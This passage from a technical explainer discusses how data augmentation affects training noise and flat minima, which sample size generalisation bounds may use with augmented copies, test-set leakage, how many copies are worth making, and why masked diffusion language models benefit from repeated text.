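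Every ten passes through the data, they paused training and measured how much the gradient, the list of slopes for all the parameters, varied between random batches of 128 original pictures. Without augmentation, the gradients were noisier at first, but the noise soon vanished as the network overfitted. Random augmentation kept it going. Late in training, the order was the same for every augmentation they tried:

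| Arrangement of copies | Gradient noise late in training |
|---|---|
| Fresh random copies, spread across batches | Highest |
| Fresh random copies, several in the same batch | Second highest |
| Four fixed copies, spread across batches | Third highest |
| Four fixed copies, all in the same batch | Lowest |

To measure flatness, they moved the trained parameters in random directions until the loss on the unaugmented pictures reached 1.0. A greater distance meant a flatter minimum. They adjusted the distances for the size of each convolutional filter, because some networks can rescale their filters without changing their output. Flatness correlated strongly with gradient noise late in training. Networks trained without augmentation, or with all the fixed copies in every batch, ended in sharper minima than those trained with random copies.

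Without augmentation, larger training sets also led to flatter minima. Strong augmentation produced similar flatness with far fewer images. The differences between augmentations mostly disappeared as the training set grew. For the weaker augmentations, flatness correlated with the exchange rate.

Less overfitting could explain the gradient noise, the flatness and the accuracy, so these results don't establish that noise causes flatness or that flatness causes accuracy. Once a network fits its training pictures almost perfectly, the gradients of the loss are close to zero on all of them and so vary little between batches. Augmentation makes a perfect fit harder, which would keep the gradients noisy even if the noise itself had no benefit.

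Flatness could also come directly from the averaged loss. The first layer of a network computes weighted sums of pixels, so for any one picture, a small change to the pixels can have the same effect as a small change to the weights. If training makes a network's output less sensitive to changes in its inputs, it may therefore also make the output less sensitive to changes in its parameters, however noisy the training was. Geiping and colleagues say that the preference for flat minima may come from both the augmented loss and the way training samples it.

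Their arrangements only partly separate these explanations. Replacing fresh copies with four fixed ones reduces the noise but also changes the loss that training minimises. Putting several fresh copies in the same batch is a cleaner comparison, because it reduces the noise without changing the averaged loss. But no arrangement changed flatness alone, so the evidence linking flatness to accuracy is still correlational.

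Geiping and colleagues also cite earlier work on networks trained on the whole data set at every step instead of on random batches. These networks matched the accuracy of ordinary training only with an explicit penalty favouring flat minima. This suggests that a penalty can replace the noise from random batches, although this penalty might also have helped for reasons other than flatness.

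## Which sample size a generalisation bound may use

For 1,000 photographs with ten copies of each, the valid sample size in Hoeffding's inequality is 1,000, not 10,000. With δ = 0.05, this gives a generalisation bound with a margin of 4.3 percentage points. Using 10,000 would wrongly reduce the margin to 1.4 points.

Suppose a fixed model relies on a feature that the transformations don't change, so it gets either all ten copies of a photograph right or all ten wrong. Its error rate on the 10,000 copies then equals its error rate on the 1,000 photographs. If its true error rate is 50%, the measured rate will be off by more than 1.4 points in about 39% of samples, whereas a bound that counts the copies as 10,000 independent examples allows at most 5%. Even with a within-example correlation ρ of 0.8 instead of 1, the bound would fail in about 34% of samples.

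### Two ways to derive n

The simplest repair is to average over the copies of each example first:

Aᵢ = (1/k) × [loss on copy 1 of example i + … + loss on copy k of example i]

Each Aᵢ lies between 0 and 1, because it is an average of losses in that range. If each original gets its own random transformations, A₁ to Aₙ are also independent and have the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to them, with n as the sample size. The copies of an example can depend on each other to any degree, because the proof uses only their average loss, Aᵢ.

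If all the originals share the same k random transformations, the Aᵢ are independent only when those transformations are treated as fixed. The bound with n still holds, but it bounds the model's risk under those particular k transformations.

The second derivation keeps all nk losses and records which of them depend on each other. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys results of this kind. These results use a dependency graph, which has one point for each random quantity. If no line joins two separate sets of points, those sets must be independent of each other. For augmented data, we can draw a line between every two copies of the same original and no others, which gives n separate clusters of k points.

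Janson's inequality, which Zhang and Amini take from a 2004 paper, extends Hoeffding's to such data. For a sum of losses between 0 and 1, it states that

probability that the sum exceeds its expected value by t or more ≤ exp(−2t² / (χ × number of losses))

where χ is the graph's fractional chromatic number. The ordinary chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that can label the points so that connected points always differ. The fractional version lets a point divide itself among several colours, which sometimes reduces the total.

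Here both numbers are k. The k copies of one original all need different colours, and k colours are enough: one for the first copy of every original, one for the second copy of every original, and so on. An average that is too high by ε corresponds to a sum that is too high by t = nkε, so the exponent is

2(nkε)² / (k × nk) = 2nε²

This is Hoeffding's exponent for n independent examples, because the dependence between the losses cancels the factor of k by which their number increased.

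The graph shows only whether two losses may depend on each other, so a correlation of 0.01 weakens the bound as much as a correlation of 1. Zhang and Amini defend this approach as practical because it is usually much easier to tell whether data are dependent than to measure how strongly.

When examples contribute unequal numbers of copies, the sample size a bound may use can be smaller than n. Suppose 999 photographs contribute one copy each and another contributes 50. In the pooled average over all 1,049 copies, that last photograph has 50 times the weight of each of the others. Janson's inequality gives a sample size of 1,049/50, or about 21, because the largest cluster determines χ. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the weighted per-example averages gives about 314. If we average the 50 copies first and give every photograph the same weight, the sample size is 1,000 again.

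Janson's inequality is more useful when the data don't divide into separate clusters. Suppose someone arranges 1,000 photographs in a ring and blends each with the next. Every blend shares a photograph with each of its two neighbours, so the blends can't be divided into independent blocks without discarding some. Two colours are enough to give neighbouring blends different colours, so the 1,000 blends count as 500 independent samples.

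### Where the effective sample size enters

Hoeffding's inequality gives n even when the copies make the average much more precise, because it uses only the range of the Aᵢ. Bernstein's inequality, another classical result, also uses their variance, s². With probability at least 1 − δ,

distance between the average and its expected value ≤ √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + ln(2/δ)/(3n)

The quantity s²/n is the variance of the overall average. By the definition of the effective sample size, call it m, this equals v/m, where v is the variance of the loss on one copy. The inequality therefore becomes

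distance ≤ √(2v ln(2/δ)/m) + ln(2/δ)/(3n)

The leading term contains the effective sample size and the remainder contains the number of originals. For a fixed model that misclassifies 10% of copies, with 1,000 originals and δ = 0.05, the margins in percentage points are:

| Data | Effective sample size | Leading term | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each original | 1,000 | 2.58 | 0.12 | 2.70 |
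| Ten copies, ρ = 0.8 | 1,220 | 2.33 | 0.12 | 2.46 |
| Ten copies, ρ = 0.2 | 3,571 | 1.36 | 0.12 | 1.49 |
| Ten copies, ρ = 0 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 separate examples | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

The two counts are consistent for a fixed model. Hoeffding's inequality uses n because it must hold even when ρ = 1, where copies add nothing. Bernstein's inequality can give a tighter bound if we know that the correlation is lower.

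The remainder stays at order 1/n because some mistakes affect every copy of a photograph. Suppose one photograph in 3,000 shows a breed of cat that the model never recognises, at any angle. A sample of 1,000 photographs will contain no such cat about 72% of the time, and then adding transformed copies of those photographs cannot reveal the problem, however many are added.

In practice, s² has to be estimated from the data. A standard version of the inequality that uses the variance of the observed Aᵢ has a remainder about seven times as large, or roughly 0.9 points here. With ten copies and ρ = 0.8, this larger remainder would add more to the bound than the copies remove.

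A bound for a trained model must hold for every candidate model at once. Bernstein's inequality still applies to a finite class if the logarithm of the number of candidates is added to ln(2/δ), but each candidate has its own effective sample size. With 2³² candidates and ten copies of each of 1,000 originals, the margin for a candidate with a 10% error rate is about 4.5 percentage points if its ρ is 0.2 and 7.7 if it is 1. Since ρ rises towards 1 as a model learns to treat copies alike, this bound may help least with the models that have best learned the invariance, even if they are the most accurate.

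### A bound for trained models, term by term

Chen and colleagues bound the excess risk, which is the expected risk of the trained model minus that of the best candidate in the class. Both risks are for real, untransformed data. Their bound assumes that training minimises the full orbit-averaged loss. For losses between 0 and 1, it has the form

excess risk ≤ 2 × (complexity of the orbit-averaged losses) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 2L × (average shift)

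The second term depends on n, the number of original examples, and augmentation does not change it. For 1,000 originals and δ = 0.05, the term is 8.6 percentage points. This is twice Hoeffding's margin because the proof uses one margin for the trained model and another for the best candidate.

The first term is the Rademacher complexity of the losses after training has averaged them over each orbit. Averaging can make these losses match random signs much less closely. For example, a two-class model that chooses a class based only on which half of a picture is brighter gets exactly one of each mirrored pair right, so its orbit-averaged loss is always ½ and can't vary to match the signs.

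If the data distribution is exactly invariant, averaging the losses over the transformations never increases the complexity. This is because the best match to the random signs after averaging is at most the average of the best matches for each transformation, and each transformed data set has the same distribution as the original. But the complexity may not fall either. A network flexible enough to fit any labels on the photographs and their mirror images together can be right on both images in some pairs and wrong on both in the rest, whichever pairs those are, so its averaged losses match random signs as well as its ordinary losses do.

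The third term is the extra error from training on the wrong distribution. The average shift is the Wasserstein distance between real and transformed examples, averaged over the transformations, and L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 again accounts for both the trained model and the best candidate. This term doesn't shrink as n grows, but it is zero if the invariance is exact.

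The plain generalisation gap of augmented data is the difference between the loss on augmented training examples and the expected loss on new augmented examples. A bound on this gap has no shift term, which can make it look stronger than it is. If someone blurs every digit beyond recognition, a model may do about equally badly on old and new blurred digits. The gap is then close to zero, but it doesn't measure how the model handles clear digits.

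Using k random copies instead of the whole orbit doesn't change n. The same reasoning applies to the per-example averages Aᵢ, and the complexity term then measures how well averages over k copies can match random signs.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds take a different approach to large model classes, applying to a random choice of model rather than a single one. Before training, one fixes a prior, which is a probability distribution over models. Training produces another distribution, typically concentrated around the trained network. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which measures how far the new distribution is from the prior. PAC-Bayes bounds have guaranteed error below 100% for some large networks where standard bounds could not.

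Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, start from a bound that Olivier Catoni published in 2007:

risk ≤ [1 − exp(−β × training error − (KL + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − exp(−β))

where β is a positive number. Suppose the training error is 5%, the KL divergence is 50, δ is 0.05 and we choose β = 1 in advance. With n = 1,000 the bound on the error rate is 15.5%. Putting in 10,000 for ten copies of each example would lower it to 8.5%, without any justification.

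Catoni's bound assumes i.i.d. examples and losses of either 0 or 1, so it doesn't directly cover augmented data. The copies are not i.i.d., and the average loss on ten copies can be 0.3. Lyle and colleagues prove that the bound still holds with the augmented training error in place of the ordinary one, as long as the data distribution is exactly invariant under the transformations. This is true whether the error is averaged over full orbits or over any number of random copies. The sample size remains n and the KL term stays the same.

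The proof depends on a single inequality about each example:

1. Catoni's argument needs an upper limit on the expected value of exp(−C × loss) for one example, where C is a positive constant.
2. With k copies, the loss becomes the average Aᵢ. The exponential is a convex function, so exp(−C × Aᵢ) is at most the average of exp(−C × loss) over the copies. For example, if C is 1 and the model gets one of two copies wrong, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.68.
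3. Because the distribution is invariant, the expected value for each copy is the same as for an original. The old limit therefore still applies.
4. Different originals are independent, so their expected values multiply as before, giving n factors.

The argument shows that k copies do not weaken the guarantee, but it does not yield a stronger one. Lyle and colleagues therefore rank the bound with augmentation as equal to the one without it. They also derive a tighter bound for augmentation, but it is intractable to compute.

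The choice of sample size matters even more when training itself minimises a PAC-Bayes bound. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, train networks in this way. Their objective is based on

training loss + (KL + ln(1/δ))/(γn) + γK

where γ is a positive number and K limits how far the loss tends to fall below its mean. The theory assumes n i.i.d. examples. The term with the KL divergence is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and n determines how strong it is. If someone made 128 copies of each photograph and counted them all, the penalty would be 128 times weaker. The mistake would then change the trained model as well as the guarantee. With online augmentation there is no fixed number of copies to count at all, and counting every copy that training uses would weaken the penalty further with each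 pass through the data.

A safer choice is to keep n as the number of original examples and use the augmented training loss. By the convexity argument, if K is valid for the loss on a single random copy, it is also valid for the average loss over several copies of the same example. The resulting bound is on the risk for augmented data, which equals the risk for real data only if the data distribution is invariant under the transformations.

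### An information-theoretic bound with three terms

Exact invariance is rare, and a bound from February 2026 does not require it. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) measures how much the trained model depends on its training data, using mutual information, which is zero if the two are independent. If a model depends only weakly on its particular training examples, its performance on them should be a good guide to its performance on new ones.

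They apply the same k random transformations to all n originals. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound on the expected difference between the risk on real data and the loss on the augmented training set is half the sum of three terms:

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| √(2 × KL divergence of real from augmented data) | Change in the distribution | More realistic copies |
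| √(2 × information about the originals / n) | Dependence on the training examples | More originals, or a more stable training method |
| √(2 × information about the transformations / k), averaged over the originals | Dependence on the transformations that happened to come up | More copies, or a model less sensitive to them |

In this bound, n and k appear separately, never as a product. Extra copies can shrink only the third term. The bound also holds on average over possible training sets, whereas the earlier bounds hold with high probability for the training set at hand.

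The first term can be very large. If we shift every picture two pixels to the right and fill the gap with black, every copy has two black columns that almost no real photograph has. The KL divergence is then infinite or nearly so, which makes the bound useless. Chen and colleagues' shift term stays moderate because it depends on how far the pixel values move, and they don't move very far.

The third term has no n in it because all the originals share the same transformations. If ten random rotations all happen to be clockwise, adding photographs doesn't correct the imbalance. Drawing new transformations for each original avoids this, because the per-example averages are then independent and unlucky draws for different photographs tend to cancel out.

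For finite groups, Bouyahia and colleagues give a simpler version that limits the information about the transformations to ln|G|, where |G| is the size of the group. With quarter-turns and k = 100, the third term then contributes about 8 percentage points. However, ln|G| is the most information that one random transformation can carry. A hundred independent ones can carry 100 times as much, which cancels the division by k. If training depends only on how often each quarter-turn occurs, there are 176,851 possible sets of counts for 100 draws, and the term contributes at most about 25 points. Using each of the four quarter-turns exactly once removes the term, because the transformations are no longer random.

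They also work through the three terms for a simple problem, estimating the mean of normally distributed data after adding random noise. Stronger noise increases the first and third terms but reduces the second, because the estimate reveals less about any one example. Noise with mean zero only makes the estimated mean less precise, so the estimate can depend less on the training data and still be worse.

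### Copies from a generator trained on the same data

Flips and rotations rely on an engineer's knowledge of which changes preserve the label, whereas a generative model learns from the n originals what new examples should look like. Each generated example depends on all the originals, so the generated examples don't fall into separate clusters. But once the originals are fixed, the generated examples are independent draws from the generator's distribution.

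Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, use this to prove a bound based on stability. A training method is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any possible example by at most β. Suppose there are n originals and g generated examples, and losses lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, the bound contains:

1. **Distribution error:** (g/(n + g)) × the distance between the generator's distribution and the real one.
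2. **Sampling error:** (√n + √g)/(n + g), plus terms with β.
3. **Generator instability:** (n ln n/(n + g)) × the largest change in the distribution of the whole generated set when one original is replaced.

The distance in the first and third terms is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1.

With 1,000 originals and no generated examples, the sampling error is about 0.032. Adding 9,000 generated examples lowers it to about 0.013. But if the generator's distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from the real one, the distribution error rises from zero to 0.09. Generating more examples reduces the sampling error further, while the distribution error approaches 0.1. These figures omit the constants, so they show only how the terms change relative to each other.

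The third term can be even larger. A big enough generated set may reveal which originals the generator was trained on, so that replacing one original changes the set's distribution almost completely. The distance is then close to 1, and with 9,000 generated examples the term is about 0.7. The term falls as g grows, but only once g is much larger than n ln n.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that generated data can make the bound shrink faster with n only if the generator's error shrinks faster than the larger of 1/√n and β ln n. They show that this condition fails in the two cases they analyse, a mixture of two normal distributions and generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. There, generated examples can still improve the guarantee by a constant factor when the training set is small and overfitting is severe. Consistent with this, images from adversarial networks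 helped a lot in their experiments when data were scarce, but helped little and sometimes did harm when the classifier already used standard augmentation.

The bound may also be far too pessimistic. A generator that reproduces its training pictures has a total variation distance of about 1 from the real distribution, because it gives all its probability to those n pictures. The bound is then worthless, yet training on many of its pictures is much the same as training on the originals.

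### Augmented test sets and leakage

The same reasoning applies to a held-out test set. For a fixed model with a 10% error rate and a correlation of ρ = 0.8 between errors on copies of the same photograph, using ten copies of each of 1,000 test photographs narrows the 95% confidence interval only from about ±1.9 percentage points to ±1.7. Counting the copies as 10,000 separate photographs would wrongly give ±0.6. Averaging the errors over the copies of each photograph and using the spread of those 1,000 averages gives a valid interval for the error rate on transformed photographs, which may differ from the rate on untransformed ones.

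A much worse error is to augment the whole data set before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose someone makes ten copies of each of 1,000 photographs, pools them and sets aside a random 20% for testing. For any given test picture, the chance that all nine other copies of the same photograph are also in the test set is about one in two million. Every one of the 2,000 test pictures therefore almost certainly has another copy of the same photograph in the training set.

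A model can exploit this without learning anything about the classes. If each photograph is given one of ten labels at random, no model can be right more than about 10% of the time on new photographs. But a model that copies the label of the most similar training picture will have a measured accuracy close to 100% if copies of the same photograph resemble each other more than they resemble other photographs. Even with only one mirror image per photograph, a random 80/20 split of the originals and mirror images leaves about 80% of the test pictures with their counterpart in the training set. If the model recognises these pairs, its measured accuracy is about 82%.

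No choice of sample size can make such a test valid. The bounds for a fixed model assume that the test examples had no influence on the model, but this model was trained on versions of the same photographs. Adding more test copies would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

Splitting the originals first and augmenting only the training part keeps transformed copies of test examples out of the training set. A generator should also be trained only on the training part, because one trained on the full data set can pass details of the test pictures into the training set. Examples that are related for reasons other than augmentation should be kept from falling on both sides of the split too. MNIST's builders kept the writers of the training and test digits separate, and Geiping and colleagues removed duplicates from CINIC-10 before they measured exchange rates.

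## How many copies are worth making, and when the gain runs out

Making more augmented copies does not always help, because copies are not new data. As the number of copies of each example grows, the precision of an average levels off at that of n/ρ independent samples, where n is the number of original examples and ρ is the correlation between copies of the same example. A trained model's accuracy need not follow the same curve. On images, accuracy often stops improving after a few copies, but language models that learn from randomly masked text can keep improving for hundreds of passes over the same text.

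### Fixed copies

Geiping and colleagues replaced each original image with one, two or four TrivialAugment copies made before training. They trained models on the copies alone, then calculated how many extra real examples would have produced the same accuracy. With one copy per original, the models were less accurate than models trained on the originals. Both sets had the same number of images, so the drop came from replacing real photographs with distorted ones. With two copies per original, the loss became a large gain, and a few copies gave most of the benefit of online TrivialAugment, which generates new copies throughout training.

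Whether replacing every original with a single transformed copy helps depends on the test set. When Geiping and colleagues tested the same models on CIFAR-10, whose images were processed slightly differently from CINIC-10's, the replacement helped once there were more than about 75,000 originals.

Fixed copies made by random flips added less than TrivialAugment copies. A picture has only two versions under flips, and four random draws include both seven times out of eight, so further draws add almost nothing. The gain from a much richer augmentation can also level off early, as it did after about three pooled copies per picture in Yang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100.

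### Several copies in one batch

Online augmentation normally uses one copy of a picture per pass. Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2019), in *Augment your batch*, put M different copies of each picture into the same batch and averaged their gradients. They kept the number of passes and training steps unchanged, so each step took M times as much computation. Validation accuracy rose on all the image networks they tried, including these:

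| Network and data | One copy | Several copies |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10, crops and flips | 93.07% | 93.78% (M = 40) |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10, crops, flips and cutout | 93.70% | 95.43% (M = 40) |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 58.25% | 62.31% (M = 8) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.30% | 76.86% (M = 4) |

The crops have 81 possible positions, and flips double that to 162 versions of each picture. A run of 100 passes with one copy per pass uses about 75 of these, while 40 copies per pass soon use them all. Cutout blanks out a randomly placed square, which multiplies the number of versions by about 900. This probably explains why the extra copies helped more with Cutout.

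The networks in the right-hand column also processed more pictures in total. To check whether that explained the gain, Hoffer and colleagues compared two ways of training ResNet-44 on batches of 640. One used ten copies each of 64 pictures, and the other used 640 different pictures and ten times as many passes, so both processed each picture equally often and took the same number of steps. The batches with repeated pictures gave an accuracy about 0.5 percentage points above the 93.07% that earlier work had reported for the other method.

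### What extra copies change in the gradient

The earlier formula for an average over copies also applies to the slope of the loss with respect to one parameter. If the slope has variance v and within-example correlation ρ, a batch of B randomly drawn pictures with M copies each gives

variance of the batch's average slope = ρv/B + (1 − ρ)v/(BM)

Adding copies while keeping B fixed shrinks only the second term, the noise from the transformations. With ρ = 0.5, going from one copy to four reduces the total variance by 37.5%.

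The effect reverses if the batch size, BM, stays fixed. With four copies of each picture, the batch holds only a quarter as many pictures, so the first term quadruples while the second stays the same. With ρ = 0.5, the total variance becomes 2.5 times as large, and the transformations' share of it falls from a half to a fifth.

Hoffer and colleagues measured the correlation, across the parameters of ResNet-44, between the gradients of a picture and its cropped or flipped copy. Like ρ, this correlation reflects how redundant the copies are, though the two measures aren't identical. Its median was 0.99 before training, 0.56 after five passes and 0.13 at the end. For two different pictures of the same class, the medians at those points were 0.99, 0.42 and 0.04. Copies were more redundant than separate pictures once training had begun, but much less redundant at the end than at the start.

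In *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021) used extra copies to separate two effects of augmentation. Augmentation changes the average gradient and adds noise around that average. Using more copies reduces the noise in each picture's gradient while preserving the change in the average.

A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with 64 distinct pictures per batch reached 61.4% accuracy without augmentation, 74.1% with one copy per picture and 74.3% with 16. The learning rate and length of training were tuned separately for each number of copies. One copy per picture therefore gave nearly all the gain. The best run with 16 copies needed half as many passes through the data as the best run with one, but about eight times as much computation.

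Extra copies were more worthwhile when Fort and colleagues fixed the batch size, so that each step took the same amount of computation. With batches of 1,024 and the same number of steps, four copies per picture raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.1% to 73.7%. With batches of 64, the benefit levelled off at about four copies, and larger numbers usually needed more steps. On ImageNet, accuracy kept rising up to the largest number they tried. *MultiGrain* (2019) had already reported a gain from repeating pictures within a batch without changing its size.

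Training on several copies of each picture can greatly reduce the computation a strong network needs to reach a given accuracy. NFNet-F3, an image network trained with 16 copies per picture, reached 86.45% accuracy on ImageNet. The much larger NFNet-F6 had reached 86.5% with one copy, but used roughly four times as much computation. Fort and colleagues also changed the learning rate, so the copies may not account for the whole difference.

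Fort and colleagues conclude that noise from the choice of pictures helps a network perform well on new data, whereas noise from the transformations does harm. Using several copies of each picture kept training stable with larger learning rates or fewer distinct pictures per batch, and either change strengthens the helpful noise. This conflicts with the idea that augmentation works mainly by making gradients noisier, for which Geiping and colleagues found only correlational evidence. Fort and colleagues found one exception. In runs much longer than the best length, fewer copies gave higher accuracy, so noise from the transformations may limit overfitting there.

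### Copies needed to estimate the averaged loss

A few copies of each picture can be enough for accuracy, even though they estimate the picture's loss averaged over all possible copies very poorly. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun (2022) measured this error in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*. They write a shift, rotation or zoom as a matrix that multiplies the list of pixel values. Averaging this matrix over all the random settings gives the average copy without generating any copies. For random shifts, the average copy is a blurred version of the picture. A similar calculation gives the covariance of the copies, which then gives the exact averaged loss of a linear model.

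Balestriero and colleagues then compared this exact value with estimates from random copies. For one 64-by-64-pixel picture and a model with random weights, a good estimate needed between 1,000 and 10,000 shifted copies. Training a linear model on thousands of MNIST digits needed fewer copies per digit, because chance errors for different digits partly cancel, but they found that it still needed at least 50.

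The number is so large for one picture because the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of copies. Training needs something different, an estimate that holds across pictures. Suppose the loss has variance 1 and ρ = 0.5, and there are 1,000 photographs. The standard errors are then:

| Copies per photograph | Average loss on one photograph's copies | Average loss across the data source |
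|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.0316 |
| 4 | 0.354 | 0.0250 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.0226 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.0224 |

Increasing the number of copies of each photograph from four to 10,000 makes the estimate for one photograph 50 times more precise, but improves the estimate for the data source by only about a tenth. Almost all the remaining error comes from having only 1,000 photographs. The gain is also limited when learning an invariance. Beyond about r/r_inv random transformations, adding more can at most halve the error.

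Training can also reduce the number of copies needed for a good estimate. Using a linear approximation, Balestriero and colleagues show that the variance of the loss across copies goes to zero as the model fits the average copy, or as its output stops responding to the directions in which copies differ. Their figure of 1,000 to 10,000 copies applies to a model that has not learned to do either.

With few originals, though, 50 copies were not enough. Linear models trained on small sets of MNIST images did worse with 50 copies per image than with the exact averaged loss, and the gap closed as the number of originals grew. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a linear model has 784 weights to fit for each output, and 50 copies each of ten originals would give only 500 images to fit them.

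### An error peak near nk

When a model has about as many weights as training examples, adding copies can make its predictions worse. Huang and colleagues analyse this for least squares without a ridge penalty, which chooses the smallest weights when several sets fit equally well. Without augmentation, its prediction error peaks sharply when the number of input variables, d, is close to the number of training examples, n. The model then has just enough weights to fit every noisy label, but fitting them requires very large weights in directions where the training data barely vary. When d is much larger than n, the model can fit the labels with smaller weights, and the error falls again.

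Huang and colleagues make k copies of each original by adding independent random noise of variance σ² to its inputs. In their main case, they also adjust each response to match the new inputs, using the correct coefficients. The stability of the fit then depends on a sum of two matrices:

covariance estimated from n random draws + σ² × covariance estimated from nk random draws

When d is close to n, the first matrix has almost no variation in some directions. The second comes from many more draws, so its variation is roughly equal in every direction. It therefore acts like a ridge penalty and nearly removes the peak. When d is close to nk, the second matrix also has almost no variation in some directions, so nothing stabilises the fit.

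In a simulation with 200 originals, five copies of each and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, only a small bump remained near 200 inputs, but a new peak appeared near 1,000. Five copies per original would therefore be especially bad for a problem with 200 originals and 1,000 inputs. Making one noisy copy of each would avoid the peak by keeping the number of training points far below the number of inputs, and making 50 would avoid it by raising the number of points far above.

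The peak near nk also appeared when Huang and colleagues left the responses unchanged, as ordinary augmentation does with labels, so adjusting the responses does not cause it. When they adjusted the responses using coefficients estimated from a separate sample of m examples, they found two peaks, one near m and one near nk.

Online augmentation behaves differently because k has no fixed limit. As k grows, the method approaches ridge regression with a penalty of σ², and the peak disappears. Offline augmentation has a finite k, so it can regularise well for one number of inputs and fail for another. Huang and colleagues note that offline copies are especially common in language processing, where useful transformations can take a lot of computation.

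An explicit ridge penalty of 0.1 removed the peak in the simulation, even with five fixed copies. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in neural networks, may have a similar effect. The analysis extends to two-layer networks without non-linear steps, but it doesn't predict where a peak would occur in an ordinary deep network, whose features change during training.

### Repeated text and random masking

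Few transformations of text are as easy and safe as mirror-flipping an image, so a simple way to get more from a small collection of text is to train on it repeatedly. An ordinary (autoregressive) language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Without added noise, every pass repeats exactly the same prediction tasks.

A masked diffusion model gets a different task each time it sees the same text. For each piece of text, the training procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. A sequence of L tokens has 2^L possible masks but only L positions at which to predict the next token. A six-token sequence therefore has 64 masks and six next-token predictions, and a 2,048-token sequence has more masks than any training run could try.

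Masking text closely resembles online augmentation. It draws a new mask each time and minimises a loss averaged over all masks, and every masked version depends on the same original text. But the masked versions aren't quite augmented copies as defined earlier, because a mask determines the target as well as the input.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, for up to 800 passes. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had a loss of 3.71 on new text after 50 passes. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, the most they tried at that size. After a single pass, the diffusion model's loss was 10.65, against 7.07 for the autoregressive model. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the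 vocabulary would give about 10.8, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing from one pass.

They describe the value of repetition with a formula from earlier work on ordinary models. If U is the number of distinct tokens and E the number of passes,

effective tokens = U + U × R × (1 − exp(−(E − 1)/R))

The constant R sets how quickly further passes lose value, and the total can never exceed (1 + R) × U. Their fits gave R of about 31 for ordinary models and about 500 for diffusion models, which implies these effective amounts of text, as multiples of the original collection:

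| Passes | Ordinary model | Masked diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 26 | 48 |
| 100 | 31 | 91 |
| 500 | 32 | 317 |
| Ceiling | 32 | 501 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude from the fitted curves that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four passes with ordinary models and about 100 with diffusion models. The bottom of the column for ordinary models is too optimistic, because under the formula an extra pass can never do harm, whereas these models overfitted and got worse. The formula also fitted their results much less closely than those of the diffusion models.

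Diffusion models have an advantage only when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. According to the fitted curves, diffusion needs about 4.5 times as much computation to overtake ordinary training each time the number of distinct tokens doubles. In tests with 500 million distinct tokens, the diffusion model did better on seven of nine language benchmarks.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with larger models. They trained a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters for 480 passes over 1 billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, and 33% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Ordinary training gave 41% and 29%, and guessing gives 25% on either test. The diffusion model's scores were still improving when training stopped.

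Diffusion models do overfit eventually. In runs of up to 1,000 passes, Ni and colleagues found that the loss on new text began to rise sooner for larger models and smaller collections. The number of useful passes also depends on what one measures, because accuracy doesn't always fall when the loss rises. When the team trained an ordinary model for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens, it gave correct answers a growing advantage over wrong ones even after its loss had started to rise. The loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer ranks first.

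### Why masking makes repetition more useful

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's advantage to the order of prediction. They first tried to give ordinary models more varied training by randomly dropping attention weights or hiding input tokens. Neither lowered the loss on new text. They then trained ordinary models to predict the same text in several different orders, one left to right and the others random. More orders lowered the loss and delayed overfitting, and with 16 orders the loss came close to the diffusion model's. This is good evidence that varied prediction tasks help, but it doesn't show that order itself causes the gain, because every new order also gives the model a new view of the text.

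Ni and colleagues propose three causes of diffusion models' advantage: prediction in any order, more computation per token, and the variety of masks. Unlike Prabhudesai and colleagues, they found that noise helped ordinary models. Hiding 10% of input tokens improved results substantially, but hiding too many made performance collapse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also helped, but neither method closed the gap with diffusion models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiment with corrupted tokens also suggests that input noise can help when text is scarce.

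*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, attributing most of the benefit to randomly dropping tokens rather than to diffusion itself. It reports that ordinary models with dropout and weight decay can match or beat diffusion models. This contradicts the other two papers' finding that noise cannot close the gap, and differences in tuning may be responsible. For example, Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same weight decay in all their runs, so they didn't test whether a stronger setting would have let ordinary models benefit from more passes.

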